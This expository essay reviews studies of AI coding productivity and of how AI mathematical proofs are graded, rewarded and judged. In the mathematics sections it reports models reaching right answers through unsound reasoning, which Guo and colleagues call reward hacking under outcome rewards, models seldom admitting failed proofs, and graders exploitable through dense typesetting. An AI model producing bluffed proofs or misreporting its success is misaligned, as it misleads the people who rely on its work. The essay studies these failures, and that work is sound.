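Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, with strict standards. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measured effect was

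change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The simple ratio of average times gave 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' predictions, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

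The models' benchmark scores may still be accurate. The agent in METR's pilot, which ran on one of the same models, sometimes got the core function right. But developers who know a project well can write that part quickly themselves, and they still have to bring the agent's code up to the project's standards. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more on new projects or unfamiliar code, and thought more reliable models could speed up even these developers.

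METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

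AI now seems to speed up the returning developers, after slowing them down before, but METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger than the estimates.

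Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged some developers too. The recorded times are also unreliable for people who worked on something else while an agent ran. And some developers said that the quality of their finished work, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they could use AI.

Surveys don't require persuading people to work without AI, but the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier results, gave the lowest estimates of AI's value to their work of any group.

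### Losing access to a higher-scoring model

METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it. To measure the effect of a benchmark gain, one would have to give the same developers models with different scores. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a natural experiment that did almost exactly this. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

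Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and measured how often their proposed changes were merged within seven days. To account for other changes in those weeks, Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, with benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points, and found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

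However, the merge rate had little room to rise. Fable 5's future users were already getting 92.7% of their changes merged before its release, and in a sample of changes from the study, the developers had merged 95% themselves. Such a merge shows only that the developer considered the work finished, which is a much weaker test than the maintainers' reviews in METR's study. And if developers correct an agent's code before merging it, a better model could save them a lot of time without changing the merge rate.

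Other outcomes had more room to change. The share of changes merged within an hour, initially around 75%, did not change when Fable 5 was available (0.0 points, interval −5.8 to +5.8). After upgrading to newer models, developers merged 2.4% more changes a week than those who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). The title of Hua's study is too strong, because the data rule out a large increase in merged work but not a moderate, useful one, and they don't measure time saved.

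Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. When Fable 5 came back, its former users chose it for only 26.9% of their changes. The harder problems that separate two models on a benchmark may be rare among the tasks people give agents.

### From more code to more software

Studies that compare developers before and after they start using agents find larger effects. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimate that Microsoft engineers who started using these tools in January 2026 merged 24% more changes than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted for the four months of the study. The authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. They point out that a count of merged changes favors small, frequent ones and can miss problems such as more complicated code.

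The gains are smaller on measures closer to the finished product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that adopting agents increased lines of code by 30% and proposed changes by 23%. Completed work items, which count only once the code is in use, did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern in research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Developers published more apps in the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

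Chen and Stratton attribute the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that maintainers often reject code that passes its tests. Flat output is therefore poor evidence against a benchmark gain, since a model can get better at writing code while the firm still waits for people to review it. Higher output wouldn't confirm the gain either, because these studies compare work with and without agents, not models with different scores.

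Human code review may also be changing. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 open-source developers before and after they began working with agents. Afterward, they wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents. If reviewers everywhere are accepting more changes, merge counts can rise even when the code is no better.

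## Correct answers and valid proofs in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can usually check only the final answer, by comparing it with the known one. Judging whether the argument behind it is valid takes an expert, unless the model writes its proof in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. Validity matters most in a proof, but people also want an explanation, and some valid proofs explain more than others.

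### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give a problem that shows how this happens. The task is to find the largest number C for which

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

holds for all real numbers a, b and c.

The three numbers all play the same role, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the left side is smallest when they are equal. If they all equal t, each root is √(t² + (1 − t)²), which is smallest at t = ½, where it is about 0.71. Three of these add up to 3√2/2, or about 2.12.

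That answer is right, and a checker that looks only at the answer would give it full marks. But the argument never shows that unequal numbers can't make the left side smaller. On other problems, assuming the numbers are equal gives a wrong answer. Suppose we want the smallest value of √x + √y, where x and y are non-negative and add up to 1. Equal numbers give about 1.41, but x = 1 and y = 0 give 1.

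A valid proof has to cover every choice of a, b and c. Each root is the length of an arrow, and the first arrow goes a to the right and 1 − b up. Laid end to end, the three arrows go s = a + b + c to the right and 3 − s up. Their total length can't be less than the straight-line distance, √(s² + (3 − s)²), which is smallest at s = 1.5, where it is again 3√2/2.

### Answers and proofs on the same problems

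In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) examined how often models get the answer right but the proof wrong. Six AI models wrote 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems, and thirteen judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or reached the last stages of selection for it. They accepted proofs with small slips if the proof would earn at least 5 of the usual 7 points.

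Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

To compare final answers with proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues used 112 problems from 2025 contests that normally grade only the answer. They asked the models for full proofs too, and had the judges grade only the solutions whose final answer was right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar answer accuracy. When solutions also needed a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Judges who wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs could account for much of Gemini's drop, but not o3's.

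The invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and in geometry. Some resemble the symmetric guess above. For example, Grok 3 Mini was asked elsewhere in the corpus to prove that certain points lie on a circle for every acute triangle. It checked the equilateral case and a numerical example, attributed the mismatch in its numbers to rounding, and concluded that the claim holds in general. When Gemini got stuck, it sometimes cited a geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist, often in proofs that had nothing to do with geometry.

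The models also reported that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Of those 114, 109 came from o3, the model whose answers were the least reliable guide to its proofs.

Sheng and colleagues found a much larger gap with their benchmark, IneqMath. It has 200 new test problems written by olympiad medallists, each of which requires finding either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. A solution has to pass five automatic judges. One checks the answer, and the other four check the steps for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and arithmetic errors.

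Across 29 models, overall accuracy was up to 65.5 percentage points lower than answer accuracy. OpenAI's o1 had an overall accuracy of 8.0%, which did not change when Sheng and colleagues raised its output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (pieces of words). Larger models found more correct answers, but their overall accuracy improved much less.

No person graded these test solutions. On a separate set of solutions that people had labelled, three of the step judges were right 91% to 96% of the time, but the arithmetic judge was right only 71% of the time. Since one failed check is enough to reject a solution, the exact figure of 8% is less reliable than the finding that the gap is large. Both studies tested models available in 2025, and later models do far better on proofs.

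### What outcome rewards do to reasoning

A gap between answer accuracy and proof validity doesn't show what caused it. One possible cause is RLVR, which in mathematics usually rewards only the final answer. A correct guess based on symmetry then earns as much reward as a valid proof, so this training could teach models to reason badly.

Before the term RLVR existed, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewards for the final answer with feedback on each step, using grade-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, but getting correct steps required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best results cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

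*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking numbers against outcome rewards. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the models' reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound reasoning | Sound among right answers |
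|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round, China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| IMO | 31 | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

About half of the right answers rested on unsound reasoning, including all 13 right answers to IMO problems. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts. But they graded the models only after training, so their results can't show whether training caused the problem. If three quarters of the right answers had been unsound before training, the same results would be evidence that training helped.

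They also warn that flawed solutions could spread through training data, saying that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning contain errors. This seems to be a slip, because their own table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers from that source with *sound* reasoning, which would leave 42.3% flawed. The concern still holds at the lower figure.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue the opposite, starting with a theorem. Let p be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Training that compares each solution with others for the same problem, as Flow-GRPO does for images, then gives these average advantages:

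Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

Flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive advantage and becomes more common, although the checker does not evaluate it. Suppose 40% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions are right 90% of the time while flawed ones are right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.54 and σ is about 0.50, so the advantage is about 0.72 for sound reasoning and −0.48 for flawed reasoning.

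The theorem is about averages, so it does not rule out the shortcuts that worry Guo and colleagues. In the example, a flawed solution with a right answer has an advantage of 0.92, the same as a sound one. If one kind of flawed reasoning, such as the symmetric guess, gives the right answer 80% of the time, its average advantage is about 0.52, so training makes it more common until the model's overall success rate passes 80%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning, but a shortcut can spread even when α is greater than β overall.

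Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with a version trained by RLVR, a before-and-after comparison that Guo and colleagues' study lacks. Earlier research had found that the original model catches up with such a trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggested that RLVR adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues found the same when they checked only the final answers. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead, even with 1,024 attempts per problem, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. AIME is the short-answer contest that leads to the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with that many attempts can get some right by luck.

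The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics problems. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model soon answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On harder questions, the share of answers that were correct rose faster than the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

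The main weakness of this evidence is that an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded the reasoning, and people checked only some of its verdicts on the hardest problems. Dekoninck and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model on 292 human-graded proofs, and it was right 70.7% of the time. Since only 36% of those proofs were correct, a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%. Wen and colleagues had the model grade each solution several times and combined the verdicts by three rules. On the human-graded proofs, however, a majority vote raised its accuracy only to 71.3%. AIME solutions may be easier to grade than olympiad proofs. Still, if the grader scores the trained model's solutions higher because of how they are written rather than how well they are reasoned, part of the measured improvement isn't real.

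A later study, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, suggests when outcome rewards are unlikely to help. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. They did not grade whether the reasoning was valid. One of their measures is how much the model's answer changes when its written reasoning is cut short at different points. The other is how often a second model predicts the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together.

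In the main experiment, training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model. But after training, the reasoning affected the answer less on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 17 it was less sufficient for the second model to work out the answer. On tasks where the trained model scored low on both measures, training it to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

This fits Wen and colleagues' formula. If a model can find the answer without using what it writes, sound and flawed reasoning lead to the right answer equally often, so α equals β and training favors neither. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues also improved them directly, without losing accuracy, by adding either measure to the reward.

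Outcome rewards probably make sound reasoning more common on problems that are hard to solve without it, but much flawed reasoning remains. None of the three recent studies had people grade the same model's reasoning before and after training, which would be needed to settle the question.

### Rewarding the proof itself

Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare, so outcome rewards can't be used on them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the proof itself, using a second model, the *verifier*, to check it.

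They began with 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. A model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score, with a reward of

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing faults that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, trained a *meta-verifier* on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself assigned those scores. The verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before.

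The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If its output has the required format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the model accurately predicts the verifier's score and describes the proof's faults. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect earns 0, the same proof with an accurate list of its faults earns up to 0.24, and a perfect proof rated as perfect earns 1. This scoring rewards the model for reporting that its proof failed, which the models in the Open Proof Corpus seldom did.

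As the proofs improved, the verifier missed more of their faults and needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had it examine each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. These automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. The labels agreed well with expert judgments when checked, but mistakes made by both the verifier and the meta-verifier could still have entered the training data.

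Mathematical experts graded the finished model's proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeekMath-V2 also outscored single attempts by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier did the grading, which makes that result much less convincing.

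The expert grades show that a model trained this way can write valid proofs of hard problems. They don't isolate the effect of the training, because Shao and colleagues didn't have experts compare the model with a copy trained on final answers alone.

### Olympiad scores from 2025 to 2026

People have graded AI proofs at several major contests, so progress as humans judge it is easier to follow in mathematics than in code. In March 2025, expert graders marked several leading models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that no model scored above 30% and that most scored below 5%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already matched top human competitors on contests that grade only the answer.

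That contrast overstates the gap between answers and proofs, because olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini's score dropped only about 8% from answers to proofs on the same problems.

| Contest | Best AI score | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| USA olympiad, March 2025 | under 30% | Experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | 83% (35 of 42) | IMO graders |
| USA olympiad, March 2026 | 95% | Three AI models |
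| IMO, July 2026 | 100% | IMO's official process |

Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming Google DeepMind's 2025 IMO score and reports that OpenAI announced the same score for its own model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its systems had scored 28 points a year earlier with proofs in specialised formal languages.

Enterprise DNA reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USA olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. A jury of three AI models graded the answers, so these scores are not directly comparable with the human grades from 2025.

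AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the IMO that July. Xiaohongshu said no language model had previously done this under the IMO's official judging, and only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Strong results had also become cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline, describes a blind-graded test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, scored 30 points, one more than a gold medal required.

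The best proof scores went from under 30% to 100% in 16 months. This is only a rough rate, because the problems change every year and the systems used very different amounts of computation. Scores on answer-only contests had little room to rise over the same period because the best models were already near the top. The human-judged scores therefore rose more, as they did for GenEval, and tracking only the answers would have missed most of the progress.

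Olympiad scores have reached their ceiling, and harder tests take more effort to grade. In June 2026, the best model solved six of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The organisers paid experts to grade the answers over two days at Harvard. According to Scientific American, a proof counted as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is the standard journals use to accept papers with minor revisions. Some answers were so close to that standard that the final scores are slightly uncertain.

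### Lenient automatic graders

Paying experts to grade every proof is impractical during training, so a model has to do most of the grading. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models grade proofs. Five models attempted 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven AI judges, the newest from late 2025, then graded the same proofs.

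The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All seven model judges passed more, from 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strictest judge by this measure, passed 38.0%.

As with GenEval, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the average. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was only 4.5 points too high, but it disagreed with the experts on about a fifth of the proofs, failing 12.3% of the valid ones and passing 39.6% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 Pro would have a similar problem if used as a reward, because about one in six of the proofs it passed (74.1% of the total) was flawed.

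The judges were too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. In combinatorics, Llama's scores were on average 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts let standard steps go unstated, while the models require them to be written out. In a training reward, excessive strictness may be less of a problem than leniency, because it mostly makes the model write a little more, while leniency rewards wrong proofs.

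Gonzalez and colleagues found that more detailed instructions did not help. When they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric written for the course, the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. They also found that two of the most lenient judges had a weak tendency to favour proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, so a model trained on their scores could learn to add symbols.

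Training a judge on human grades works better, at least for problems like those in its training data. Dekoninck and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter grader on 1,733 proofs from their corpus, nearly all at high-school level. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on other proofs from the same mix of contests, but only from 72.1% to 75.0% on proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

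## Valid proofs and proofs that people find useful

Beyond validity, mathematicians usually want a proof to show why a theorem is true and to contain ideas that work on other problems. These qualities matter more now that AI systems produce so many valid proofs. In First Proof's third round in October 2026, the best system solved nine of ten research-level problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). In June, the best system had solved six.

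Two valid proofs of the same result can differ greatly. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) prints two AI-written solutions to a problem about rooks on a 2025 by 2025 board. Each rook attacks the nearest rook in every direction along its row and column, and the task is to place as many rooks as possible without any rook attacking four others.

One solution starts from the fact that every rook must be first or last in its row or column, because otherwise it would have other rooks on all four sides. Each rook inside the border can therefore be matched with an empty border square. If the rook is the leftmost in its row, for example, the square at the left end of that row is empty. No other inside rook is matched with that square, because each row has only one leftmost rook, and the same reasoning applies in the other three directions. There can't be more rooks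 than the 8,096 border squares, and filling the border reaches that number.

The other solution defines several sets of rooks, counts their overlaps and then corrects for the first and last occupied rows. It is 127 words shorter. Two people who compared the solutions both found the first one wordier but also more elegant, more insightful and easier to follow.

### Five measures for correct proofs

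Petrov and colleagues built a benchmark called ProofRank to compare proofs on a large scale. It has 382 competition problems with known final answers, and 13 models wrote full solutions to them. An open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, first checks whether the answer is right and whether the solution justifies every step. Two models' solutions to a problem go into the comparison only if both pass. The benchmark has five measures:

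- *Conciseness* is how little of the text one could cut without changing the argument.
- *Computational ease* is how well a proof avoids long calculations and case-by-case checks.
- *Cognitive simplicity* is how easy the argument is to follow.
- *Diversity* is how widely a model's correct solutions to one problem vary in technique, over four attempts.
- *Adaptivity* is how often a model can give a correct proof using a technique it was told to use.

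To measure conciseness, a language model shortens each proof as much as it can while keeping the logic intact. The measure is

compressibility = words in the original / words in the shortened version

Suppose a 900-word proof shrinks to 600 words and a 500-word proof of the same result shrinks to 200. The ratios of original to shortened length are 1.5 and 2.5, so the longer proof counts as more concise because less of it was padding. If the ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger one, the comparison is a tie.

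GPT-OSS-120B judges two of the measures, computational ease and cognitive simplicity, by reading both proofs and picking one. Petrov and colleagues then turn the comparisons on all five measures into Bradley–Terry ratings, the method Chatbot Arena uses for votes. On their scale, a lead of 400 points means a 73% chance of winning a comparison.

Adaptivity is the only quality for which one direction is clearly better. A student may need steps that an expert would rather skip, and a long calculation can be easier to trust than a clever shortcut.

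### Accuracy and proof style

Between them, the three most accurate models ranked first on four of the five measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most concise proofs and the least calculation, GPT-5.4 had the simplest arguments, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the most adaptive. Across all 13 models, however, accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with every measure except adaptivity. The correlation with adaptivity was 0.89, which is unsurprising because that measure counts only correct proofs.

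The correlations are low because the pattern among the top models does not hold for the other ten. The more accurate of those ten tended to write proofs with more calculation and harder arguments. Their accuracy has a rank correlation of about −0.6 with both computational ease and cognitive simplicity, calculated from the published ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifth in accuracy, but its proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. It often restated the goal at the start and the result at the end.

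Thirteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. With thirteen, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

Successive models from the same developer give a rough idea of the trend. In this table, accuracy is a percentage and the other figures are ratings.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash to 3.7 Flash |
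|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.3 → 93.4 | 47.9 → 72.0 | 29.8 → 71.2 |
| Conciseness | 1295 → 1944 | 1144 → 1973 | 1117 → 463 |
| Computational ease | 1566 → 1609 | 988 → 1636 | 1260 → 852 |
| Cognitive simplicity | 1338 → 1256 | 1266 → 1306 | 1247 → 1096 |
| Diversity | 1236 → 1135 | 1311 → 1246 | 1094 → 1227 |
| Adaptivity | 1484 → 1619 | 1049 → 1431 | 1025 → 1314 |

Accuracy and adaptivity rose in all three cases, but the other measures moved in different directions. DeepSeek's proofs became far more concise and needed much less calculation, while those of Google's Flash models became wordier, heavier on calculation and harder to follow, even though the models' accuracy more than doubled. Greater correctness evidently doesn't determine a proof's style. Like other comparisons of successive models, these can't isolate the effect of training models for correctness.

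Style also depends on what the user asks for. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged 11 of the models to be brief, the median gain in conciseness was more than 1,100 points, but accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and by 31.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models left out difficult steps or asserted them without proof, so their solutions no longer passed the check for completeness. A milder request produced 57% of the gain in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy. Asking for simpler arguments or lighter calculation lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

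A reward for short proofs could have the same side effect, unless the developer also rewarded completeness.

### Wrong proofs that look simple

Petrov and colleagues also ran the comparison with incorrect solutions included. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings for conciseness and computational ease each fell by about 375 points. Step 3.5 Flash, which solved only 34.3% of the problems, rose to first place for computational ease and diversity.

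A wrong proof can be simpler than a valid one because it leaves out whatever made the problem hard. In the inequality with three square roots, guessing that a, b and c are equal takes far less work than the valid argument, so anyone comparing the two for simplicity alone would pick the guess.

That guess also gives the right answer, so checking final answers would not catch it. When Petrov and colleagues removed only solutions with wrong answers, most of the ratings moved partway back towards the original ones. A score for style is therefore safe to use as a reward only if it depends on a check of the whole argument. Even that check makes mistakes. ProofRank's was right on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions, and most of its errors were accepting incomplete proofs.

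### How well the measures match people's judgments

ProofRank's automatic measures approximate qualities that people care about, and language models do most of the judging. To test the measures, three of its authors and one outside annotator with olympiad-level experience compared pairs of solutions, making 112 judgments for each quality. When one person had a preference and the other had none, that counted as half an agreement.

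| Quality | Agreement between people | Agreement of the automatic measure with people |
|---|---|---|
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Insight | 85.1% | not measured |
| Elegance | 83.0% | not measured |

The judge model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on computational ease and cognitive simplicity. Conciseness is a much more doubtful measure, because agreement was not far above the 50% expected from random choices. The annotators explained that solutions were wordy in different ways and that each annotator had noticed different parts. Counting words would have matched people's choices even less often, at 42.3%. Yet the models differ most on conciseness, by about 1,800 points, so the largest differences in ProofRank have the least support from people's judgments.

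Annotators agreed well about how insightful proofs were, although ProofRank doesn't measure insight. Image raters, by contrast, agreed most when their task resembled a checklist. The annotators' judgments of insight correlated only weakly with their judgments of cognitive simplicity (0.28), so a simplicity score can't substitute for an insight score. The study was small, and the outside annotator made only 22 comparisons for each quality. Its results on competition problems also may not apply to research, where a proof matters partly for what others can build on it.

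There is less evidence on whether people find correct mathematics helpful when they are working on a problem themselves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, 2023), people ranging from undergraduates to professors used three chat models for help with undergraduate-level proofs. They generally found correct answers more helpful, with notable exceptions. The best of the three models was GPT-4, so the relationship may be much stronger or weaker with current models. The study still shows that evaluators need to ask about correctness and helpfulness separately.

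### What experts notice in AI proofs

First Proof's referees read AI proofs much as they would a journal submission. In the second round (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026), at least two experts reviewed each of 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it. They gave the most weight to correctness but also commented on new ideas, exposition and citations.

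Some solutions were nearly ready to publish. One system solved a problem about differential equations with random terms using a new approach, different from the human solution, that impressed the referees. But the referees repeatedly found that AI solutions gave great detail on the routine parts and little on the hardest steps. Some stated without proof that a key claim followed from standard arguments, or cited papers that did not contain the claim. A compressibility ratio would detect the excess detail but not the missing explanation.

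Several solutions to another problem followed an earlier paper by the person who contributed the problem, in places line by line, and never cited it. Even if the mathematics is correct, a reader of such a proof can't tell where the idea came from or what else people have done with it.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes a similar complaint about AI writing and also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. They lose that information if every step reads equally smoothly. A preference for smooth text, even a person's own, could therefore make a proof harder to understand.

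AI proofs also seem to rely on different material from human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI systems tend to build long chains of reasoning from basic tools, where human authors cite more advanced, established results. The citations in separate AI proofs resembled each other almost twice as much as they resembled those in human proofs. In ProofRank, 24% of correct AI solutions used a technique that did not appear in the human solutions Petrov and colleagues had collected. Many of these AI solutions turned geometry problems into calculations with coordinates or complex numbers. The collection was incomplete, so the unmatched techniques are not necessarily new.

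A proof that takes an unfamiliar route can be valuable if it reveals a connection that people had missed. It can also be harder to learn from, because readers get less help from theorems they already know.

### A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof was written as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal proof language.

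The checks leave little doubt that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is valid. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also found no errors. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release.

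A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If a formal version accidentally allows zero, then a = 0 and b = c is a solution, and a program can correctly prove that version false. Rubinstein published the formal statements for the Riemann hypothesis with an explanation of why they match the usual ones.

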